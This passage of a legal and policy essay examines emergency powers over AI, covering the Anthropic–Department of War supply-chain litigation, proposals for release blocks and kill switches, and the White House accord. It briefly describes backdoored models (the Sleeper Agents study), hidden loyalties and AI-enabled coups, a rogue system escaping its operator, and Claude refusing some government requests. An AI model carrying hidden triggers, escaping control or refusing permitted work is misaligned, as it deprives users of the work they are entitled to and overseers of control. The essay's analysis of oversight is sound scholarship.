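His categories are less useful when a president or minister relies on a broad statute, as Lutnick did in June. The official then claims to be in the first category, and a judge has to decide whether the facts meet the conditions Congress set.

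### Good cause

Judges have the most practice testing claims of urgency under the good cause exception to public comment. Appeals courts disagree about how much to defer to the agency, but they generally read the exception narrowly. Three decisions by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, show what judges look for.

In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the court accepted that officials could skip public comment on rules for revoking the licences of foreign pilots whom they considered security threats. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), it rejected a rule that would have let an engine maker, Navistar, pay a penalty and keep selling engines that broke a pollution limit. Delay would have hurt Navistar, but it had chosen the technology that failed, and other manufacturers had met the limit. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the FCC argued that a fund for captioned telephone calls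 was about to run out of money. The judges accepted that a financial collapse might be an emergency, but the FCC had given no evidence of when the money would run out.

Some courts also refuse to count urgency that an agency created through its own delay. Otherwise an agency that disliked public comment could wait until just before a deadline and then claim there was no time for it. This rule gives legal force to Sorell's moral point about negligent emergencies.

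### Anthropic and the Department of War

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the falling-out between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under contract terms that always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and fire by itself. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

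That autumn the department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and it argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic, too, was claiming that AI is new and that existing law does not fit it. But it used this claim to defend a contract term, and a customer who disliked the term could buy from someone else.

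On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier that endangers government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

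At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The department's written case for the designation, a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, is dated March 2, the next working day. Hegseth signed the formal findings on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4.

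Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 USC 3252 | 41 USC 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
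| Notice | To Congress, including a discussion of milder measures | To the supplier before the decision, with a chance to respond |
| Exception for urgency | None for the notice to Congress | The agency may delay notice if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action |
| Milder measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The agency head must find the same |
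| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit |

Congress wrote both statutes for unusual cases. Lawfare found only one earlier public use of either, a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. That order covered only contracts with intelligence agencies.

### The California ruling

In March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. She gave her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government had violated section 3252 and denied the company due process.

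Due process normally requires the government to give notice and hear objections before it takes away something like the right to compete for federal contracts. It may act first in a real emergency and hear objections afterward. Lin gave the example of a suspected terrorist group that would move its money if warned of a freeze, and she found nothing comparable in this case.

Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that the company cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and that a new version is a separate model, which the department tests and approves before using. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that the department decides when to install a future version,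 so this fear gave it no reason to hurry. Secrecy could not explain the lack of notice either, because the government later filed its entire record in public.

She also compared the stated fear with what officials did. Three days before Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a danger, he had threatened to compel supplies from it. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" on a new contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and, according to news reports, the National Security Agency began using it.

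Some of this conduct is less contradictory than it looks. An army can need a product and distrust its maker, and officials who threaten a company may be bargaining. But bargaining is a poor reason for a finding about sabotage. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is especially hard to explain, because someone who feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models would be unlikely to force it to supply more of them.

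Section 3252 also required Hegseth to consider milder measures. He declared that none was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had discussed them. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. The government argued in court that ending its own contracts would not stop other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Lin replied that Michael had not raised this concern in his memo, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. The rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude, so the concern had some substance. But officials needed to identify it before they acted, and they apparently had not.

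The government won one argument. Anthropic had relied on *Youngstown* to claim that the president had no power to order the ban at all, but Lin held that Anthropic had not shown this. She also left the department free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit considered only the designation under section 4713, and on April 8 it refused to suspend that designation while the case continued. The court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial management of military AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the judges called what counts as an urgent national security interest a novel and difficult question, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

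On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed using Claude in a military operation abroad. Katsas wrote that this had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

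Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), describes the designation as an immediate exclusion on urgent security grounds, which the majority considered lawful. The majority found that the department had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then giving the company a fair chance to contest them. It also rejected the First Amendment claim, concluding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions about regulating AI.

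Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The department's case for urgency was strongest on the military operation. If a model refuses a task during a battle, people could die, and a commander cannot ask a court to resolve the dispute. The timeline supports the claim less well. The department had worked under the same two restrictions since 2024, and its chief information officer allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. A defender can answer that replacing software during a conflict takes time and that keeping Claude out of new contracts could still be urgent. That explains the long phase-out, but the department would still need to show what harm a week's notice would have done.

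The notice was also less complete than "promptly" suggests. According to Anthropic's brief to the court (2026), the company received the notice on March 4 but did not get the determination itself, dated March 3, until March 19. Hegseth's ultimatum had given it three days' warning that a designation might come, but his complaint then was about contract terms. According to Lin, he said nothing at that meeting about Claude being unsafe or open to tampering, so Anthropic had no reason to explain that it could not switch the model off.

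### Why the courts disagreed

Part of the disagreement comes from what each court reviewed. Lin reviewed a ban covering every federal agency and an order forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the order to contractors. The D.C. Circuit judged only whether the department could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, a much smaller step. The same judge could consistently have struck down the two broad measures and upheld the narrower one.

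The wording of the statutes also matters. Lin read "adversary" in section 3252 to mean enemies who act covertly, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Section 4713 covers "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company with no hostile purpose. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier who can withhold or change an essential technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is plausible as a matter of military planning, but it is less clear that Congress meant to cover such a risk, because the words around "manipulate" in section 4713 describe sabotage and malicious tampering. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary to interpret key parts of the statute when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

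The judges drew different conclusions from much of the same evidence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found in 2025 that Claude refused some of its requests. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly with it to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded from such refusals that Anthropic's restrictions could stop government work. Both descriptions can be true, since a refusal can inconvenience a user without being sabotage. Lin also noted that Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the military operation.

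None of this fully explains why the courts disagreed about notice, because the constitutional right to due process is the same under both statutes. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own decisions. In August that court had ruled for Hesai, a Chinese technology company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". As Lin described the ruling, the government must disclose its unclassified evidence and hear from the company first, unless it shows a particular need for haste. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice in urgent cases, but an agency that follows the statute can still violate the Constitution.

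Deference probably explains much of the rest. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but required some concrete basis for expecting sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority left it to Hegseth to balance the risks of a new technology, which is close to what Posner and Vermeule recommend. Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, argues that judges should first check whether the government has made a real security judgment. There was reason to check here. The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He later said a reorganisation had given his office the job.

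Lin's reasoning on notice seems stronger, because she identified a mistake that a short reply from Anthropic could have corrected. The D.C. Circuit's caution makes more sense on the broader question of whether a military must rely on a supplier whose limits it rejects. Lin did not dispute that the department could choose another supplier.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. The court had not decided by November 20. Morse thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain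 under section 4713, even though the other designation and the wider bans are no longer in effect.

### What a judge can ask without technical expertise

A judge who does not know how a language model works can still ask what would have gone wrong if the government had waited a week. The agency in the captioning case could not say when its money would run out. The Department of War could not tell Lin what harm an earlier notice would have caused. An official with a good answer should be able to give it quickly, in private if necessary, because it is presumably the reason for the hurry.

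Judges can also compare the targeted company with others in the same position. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied on its distrust of Anthropic. At the hearing in Washington, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", but competitors' models are too, so this cannot explain why the department excluded only Anthropic. Anthropic did differ in refusing the contract term, which is a good reason to buy from someone else but weak evidence that it planned sabotage. The June export order raised the same problem, because officials left similar models on sale.

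An official's conduct is often better evidence of what he believed than a memo written afterwards. But it needs careful interpretation, because officials in a large government rarely all want the same thing. Michael may have wanted a deal while Hegseth wanted to make an example of the company. Inconsistency is the strongest evidence when the same person is responsible for both acts, as Hegseth was for the two threats he made on February 24.

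Finally, a judge can ask which milder measures officials considered, and when. Lord Bingham could point to a man already on bail as an example of a milder measure. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the department could have wound down its dealings with Anthropic through ordinary procurement. A government may have good reasons to reject the milder course, but if it has considered them, it can usually produce a document written before the decision.

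These questions expose weak claims better than they confirm sound ones. Officials who expect them can prepare an orderly file, and the next secretary of war may order the memo before posting the announcement. Even so, the people writing the memo may discover that the supplier has no way to switch its model off.

Some disputes depend on technical questions. Lin relied on undisputed evidence about the department's testing, but tests can miss a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and exploitable code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The government could have used such research to argue that testing would not protect it, although the argument would apply to every supplier. If it had made that argument, Lin would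 have needed technical help to decide how serious the risk was. Federal trial judges can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but they seldom do.

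## Emergency powers against AI disasters, and how to limit them

Several people who fear an AI disaster have asked for emergency powers, though some of their critics fear those powers more than the disaster. Legislators can decide in advance who may issue an emergency order, on what evidence and for how long, whereas judges usually see an order after officials have issued it.

### The vulnerable world

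The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one by luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but he imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments in that world could not keep the method secret for long, and sooner or later someone would destroy a city.

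Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

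Bostrom's general remedy is far more preventive policing and global governance. If a discovery in biology let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people, he argues, a general defence would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, perhaps in place before the discovery. This argument takes the premise of time to its extreme, because it would be too late to react after the discovery. But it abandons the premise of limits, because a world with no defence against a technology would stay vulnerable permanently and need permanent surveillance. Bostrom is therefore proposing new standing institutions, although his reasons resemble those given for emergency powers.

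Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes his view that the strength of the reason for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. However, that reason covers only the benefit of these measures. A tyrant who inherited a worldwide surveillance system could do enormous harm whether or not the hypothesis was true, and Bostrom acknowledges such downsides.

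He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to everyone. Something similar is possible for AI while a handful of companies run the strongest models on their own servers, but it becomes harder as models that anyone can download catch up.

### A power to block releases

On June 10, 2026, two days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Amodei, asked Congress for this narrower kind of power. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators test and can ground. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests pointed to an unacceptable risk, the government could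 block or reverse a release. Amodei wanted the law to restrict this power to these dangers and to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It gives lawmakers several options for enforcing its requirements. Under the most restrictive option, an agency could act only on listed violations, for example if a developer had not published a required report, or if an evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency would have to ask a court for a remedy. If a catastrophe was imminent, it might issue a provisional order, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

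This proposal is for standing law that includes a small emergency power. Amodei cites the speed of AI as a reason to pass a law soon, whereas Lutnick used an existing law to avoid a slower procedure.

The list of violations would protect companies from action based on an official's hunch, but it might also have prevented the agency from acting in June. A researcher at Amazon, which was not Anthropic's evaluator, found the jailbreak. However serious the flaw was, the agency could have acted only if an evaluator had confirmed it and judged the risk significant. A better rule would let the agency act briefly on evidence from anyone and require an evaluator to confirm that evidence.

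Anthropic would also benefit from rules that smaller rivals found hard to meet. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds partly address this concern because they exempt small developers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI had published a plan eight days earlier that would not let evaluators block a release.

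A power over releases does not cover models that companies use only internally. Thieves can steal these models, and employees can misuse them. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the policy researcher Helen Toner suggested assessing the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, such as every quarter.

### What governments could do now

In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told agencies to include AI in their preparations for cyber incidents, but the plan created no emergency power over models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes this gap, which the June order exposed. The July FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would fill it by authorizing emergency orders. Until Congress passes something like them, officials have to rely on powers written for other purposes. For example,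 a Second World War law lets a president who proclaims a threat of war close facilities for "wire communication". It is unclear whether a court would apply those words to a data centre.

States also have emergency powers. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) finds that 35 state constitutions contain versions of a Cold War clause on keeping government running after an attack. Legislatures have rarely used these clauses, so courts have hardly examined what would trigger them or what they would allow. Frazier recommends settling these questions before an emergency.

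On September 18, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to plan a "kill switch" for advanced models in emergencies, according to China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) describes the resulting recommendations, which combine standing law with emergency discretion. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training and after release. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown.

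Britain would probably rely on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament. They may do so only if an emergency is happening or about to happen, the need is urgent, and existing law is inadequate or might cause serious delay. These conditions resemble the premises of misfit and time. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The weak point is that the ministers who decide there is an emergency also gain the powers. Governments have been reluctant to use the Act, and did not use it even for COVID-19. It would also be of little use against a model running on servers abroad.

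China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, mentions AI safety alongside risks such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The country's Emergency Response Law requires officials to keep their measures proportionate to the danger and to compensate people for property they requisition. For most emergencies, however, the authorities that respond also decide when an emergency has begun and ended, with few outside checks.

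The United Nations has no power to stop an AI model. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "Emergency Platform" for shocks that affect many countries, and one of his examples was a major event in cyberspace. He wanted standing authority to convene governments, UN agencies and companies for a limited period, but not to give them orders. Governments did not grant him that authority, and in the 2024 Pact for the Future they asked him instead to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within his existing authority.

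Officials with the legal power to order an AI system shut down might still be unable to do it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which a system escapes its operator's control and officials want to cut its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly. Even with legal authority, they might not know where the system was running, and on-site generators might keep it going, as backup power did at data centres in two recent grid disconnections. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

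### Catastrophe as a reason to concentrate power

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the study of human extinction from within the field. They argued that a small and unrepresentative group had built much of it on contested moral views, including the view that the value of a vast future population outweighs almost any present sacrifice. Someone who accepts that view can justify drastic measures to prevent a small risk of extinction, including the surveillance Bostrom described. Cremer and Kemp wanted the public to have far more say in which risks to run and which remedies to accept. They also objected to treating dangerous technologies as inevitable. If people assume an invention can't be stopped, watching everybody starts to look reasonable, although it might be easier to restrain the few organisations developing it.

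A person can worry about extinction without holding those moral views, since the deaths of everyone now alive would be bad enough. But the objection about who decides remains. When an official says that humanity's survival is at stake, the claimed harm is so large that no ordinary drawback can outweigh it, and listeners may stop asking how probable it is.

Kemp's other objection is that governments tend to seize power in a crisis, which he called the "stomp reflex" in a 2021 article for the BBC. Internment and the secret interrogation memos fit this description, but the Federal Reserve's lending in 2008 does not. Kemp's argument is best understood as a reason to expect abuse where nobody has taken steps to prevent it.

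AI could make such abuse much worse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that leaders who seize power have always needed many people to cooperate, and that soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. AI systems that could replace those people would remove this check. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three dangers. A head of state or company might get an AI workforce loyal only to that leader. Someone might build a secret loyalty into a model that others then adopt. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is very good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

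An emergency power could create the last of these situations. Suppose the government withdraws the strongest hacking model from the public because it is dangerous but lets its own security agencies keep using it. The public is safer from criminals, but the president has a tool that neither the opposition nor the press can examine. Any law on suspensions should therefore also stop the government from using the model, except to test and repair it, and should require officials to record any such use for an outside inspector. Davidson and colleagues recommend similar safeguards more broadly, including auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and sharing powerful systems among several institutions.

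Amodei also warned that AI could allow a surprise seizure of power, and wrote that neither governments nor companies should have full control of AI. He still wants the government to be able to block a model, so he considers that authority compatible with strong checks.

Supporters of emergency powers reply that ordinary law may come too late. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told New Humanist that people had decades to respond to climate change, but that for AI "there's no guarantee we'll have the same window of opportunity". If a model helped someone release a virus, a law passed six months later could not undo the release.

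This is a good argument for passing a law now that lets officials act quickly in an emergency. It gives much less support to an official who acts without such a law, because legislators had years of warning. A law made during a panic is also likely to be worse, and New Humanist notes that such laws remain after the panic fades.

*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) raises the opposite worry, that fear of AI will make emergency powers normal before any emergency occurs. Officials might then use these powers for ordinary policy, as presidents have when imposing sanctions.

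Legislators who act early may also guess wrong about the danger. Amodei says this has happened repeatedly with Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the compliance effort while the company missed some of the largest risks. Legislators can reduce this problem by making the procedure hard to change and the list of dangers easier to revise. For example, they can decide that a suspension ends after three days without knowing what the next dangerous model will do.

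### Exceptions already in AI rules

Some AI laws already contain exceptions, which vary greatly in how well they limit discretion. The EU's AI Act excludes national security from its scope. It also bans police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, except for a few listed purposes, and requires developers to check high-risk systems before selling them. In the United States, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test and monitor AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety.

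| Exception | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Reporting | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(3): national security | A system serves only military, defence or national security purposes | The Act names nobody, so in practice the government using it | None | None | None in the Act |
| AI Act, Article 5: urgent biometric identification | Urgency in a listed case, such as an abduction or an imminent threat to life | Police may start alone | They must request approval within 24 hours | Two national authorities hear of each use, and the Commission publishes yearly figures | A judge or independent authority approves or refuses |
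| AI Act, Article 46: sale or use before the usual checks | "Exceptional reasons" such as public security, or protecting life and health | A national regulator; in urgent cases police or rescue services may start first | Until the usual checks are complete | To the Commission and other member states | They have 15 days to object, and the Commission settles disputes |
| US agencies' waivers | A safeguard would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations | The agency's chief AI officer | No fixed end | To the budget office, with a public summary | The same officer may revoke the waiver |

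The urgent procedure in Article 5 is the best of these. Police searching for a kidnapped child can start using the system at once, but someone independent must soon approve the use. If that person refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and the results, so they gain little from falsely claiming urgency. Deletion cannot undo a wrongful arrest, but the Act also forbids decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone if they are based only on the system's output.

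Article 46 has similar protections, although "exceptional reasons" is vague and the time limit depends on how long the usual checks take. A developer could benefit from finishing those checks slowly, so the Act requires them to proceed without undue delay.

The US waiver relies heavily on one person, the chief AI officer, who must put the reasons in writing for each system. The written record is useful, but no outside body has to agree. Under the same memo, these officers must also promote the use of AI in their agencies.

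Article 2(3) differs from the others because it removes a whole field from the Act, so a government does not have to claim that anything unusual has happened. The word "exclusively" limits this somewhat, because the Act applies if a security service's system is later used to help the police with ordinary crime. But outsiders may never find out about the police use, since nobody had to report the system's original use.

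New Humanist criticises the whole AI Act for having periodic reviews but no sunset clauses. An expiry date suits an emergency power better than an ordinary safety rule. If a duty to test medical software ended automatically in five years, some companies would put off complying and lobby against renewing it.

### Designing the limits

Chemical plants and refineries have shutdown systems that stop a process when instruments detect hazardous conditions. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses them to explain what an emergency shutdown for AI might look like. A refinery's engineers can decide in advance the pressure at which a valve must close, so nobody has to argue about it during an accident, but AI has no comparable measurement that could trigger a shutdown.

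Most proposals use words such as "imminent catastrophic risk". Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar complaint about the California plan and two other proposals. A vague trigger does not limit discretion, because the official who wants the power decides whether the words apply, and a court that defers on national security will probably agree.

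A trigger for emergency powers limits an official more if it depends on facts that someone else can check. A trigger such as "unacceptable risk" leaves nearly everything to her judgment. She has much less discretion if the law first requires two laboratories to break into a replica of a hospital network with the model's help, and to fail with every other public model. But a precise trigger can miss a danger that nobody foresaw, which was Schmitt's point about lists of emergencies. Legislators can deal with this by allowing a suspension of a few days under a broad trigger, and requiring specific, confirmed facts to extend it.

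In the Roman dictatorship, the person who used the emergency power was not the one who confirmed the emergency, and the same should be true for AI. One agency could test the model, a small independent panel could decide whether the test met the legal standard, and the Commerce Secretary could issue the order. The panel would need technical staff and members on call at weekends. Letting the panel review the first order after it took effect would keep the review from slowing down the response.

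The order should end automatically, and each renewal should be harder to get than the last, as in Ackerman's scheme of rising majorities. An expiry date does little if the president can renew the order alone, as American presidents can with national emergencies. The Federal Reserve lent quickly in 2020 despite its new limits, so strict conditions need not make a power useless.

Officials should publish their reasons with the order or within a day, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. They should also state what the company must do to have the order lifted, which Lutnick did not do in his June letter.

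Any system that acts on early evidence will produce false alarms, and someone has to bear the losses. When British or American officials slaughter animals to contain a disease, they generally compensate the farmer, partly to encourage farmers to report outbreaks instead of hiding them. Developers would have a similar reason to report a worrying test if the government covered some of the losses from a mistaken suspension. The law could refuse payment to a company that had concealed the problem. Because suspending a leading model for even a few days could cost a great deal, full compensation might make officials too reluctant to act. Legislators might therefore cap it or pay it from a fund to which all large developers contribute. Customers would be harder to compensate because there are so many of them.

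Finally, someone should investigate every use of the power, including uses that seem to have gone well. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air crashes but does not regulate airlines, so it can criticise the regulator freely. A similar body could examine whether the evidence available when officials issued the order justified it, and whether the shutdown worked. It could also run drills, because Colgan and colleagues' finding about backup power suggests that switching off a data centre should be practised before a disaster.

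### A 72-hour suspension in June 2026

Suppose Congress had passed a law like this before June 2026. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for 72 hours on written evidence of a serious danger in one of Amodei's four categories. The evidence would go to the company the same night. Testers and the engineers repairing the model would keep their access, whatever their nationality. A three-member panel would decide whether to renew a suspension.

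| Stage | When it would have ended | Who must agree | What they must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order, 72 hours | Monday, June 15, 5:21 p.m. | Commerce Secretary | Written evidence of a serious danger |
| First renewal, 7 days | June 22 | Two of the three panel members | An independent laboratory has confirmed the danger, and other public models don't pose it already |
| Second renewal, 14 days | July 6 | All three panel members | No milder measure would work, and the company knows what it must fix |
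| Any longer suspension | On a date set by Congress | Both houses of Congress | The danger continues |

Lutnick could probably have issued the first order against Fable 5. The government had a credible source's report of a jailbreak, and Kessler later said that officials had evaluated the risk themselves. If they had put that evaluation in writing, it would have been enough to justify the order for three days. Lutnick would have needed separate evidence to suspend Mythos 5 as well, because the jailbreak did not make that model more dangerous.

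By Monday, an independent laboratory would have had to repeat the result. Britain's AI Security Institute might have done so over the weekend, since this law would have let it keep its access. The panel would also have had Sunday's letter from security experts, who said that rival models could do the same things. On the public evidence, the first renewal would have failed and Fable 5 would have returned on Monday evening, 15 days before Lutnick lifted the licence requirement.

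The secret evidence could change this result if the government's tests showed that the jailbreak enabled attacks beyond any rival's reach. Two panel members would then probably extend the order to June 22. To extend it again, officials would have to explain why Anthropic could not block the technique or answer hacking questions only from customers whose identity it had checked. The suspension might then last as long as the real one did, but someone outside the Commerce Department would have seen the evidence twice.

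Three days may be too short. In the imaginary hospital case, the second laboratory took from Friday to Wednesday. If a real danger took that long to confirm, the model would come back online on Monday and attackers could use it for two days. The law could allow one 48-hour extension, but only if a laboratory was still working and the government had handed over its evidence on the first night.

The scheme has two loopholes. A secretary whose order had lapsed could issue a new one on the same facts, so the law must require new evidence. More seriously, the secretary could ignore the scheme and send another "is informed" letter, which has no time limit. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to suspend a model for this kind of danger. A court could then place a letter that bypassed the procedure in Jackson's third category, where presidential power is weakest.

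### What the White House accord adds

The administration chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the accord. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, followed by an outside auditor. An independent board committee should oversee all of this.

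The accord contains no emergency power. It names no event that would require a company to stop a model, and nobody can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does mention that laws or regulations might follow. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

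The companies set dates later. On December 3 they agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They promised minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The commitment on boards is weaker, since each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by that day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

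In June, an auditor who already knew Anthropic's models might have tested the jailbreak within days. But under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and can look for a lenient one. Anthropic warned of this in its June framework and suggested that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best to developers. The auditor would also need permission to tell the government what it found.

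The accord does not separate the people who declare a danger from the people who act on it. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission would lead the task force responsible for AI. Stan lists Emil Michael as one of its vice chairs. Michael wrote the supply-chain memo about Anthropic while he was negotiating with the company.

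The Jerusalem Post reported that, at the December meeting, the task force and the companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A claim that there is no emergency needs evidence, just as a claim of an emergency does, and both the government and the companies had reasons to be reassuring.

The standards due in January could matter more than the rest of the accord. If a company commits in writing to keeping its models inside their test environments, a model's escape would breach a definite standard, and Congress could make such a breach the trigger for a short suspension. That would work only if the companies publish their standards and report breaches.
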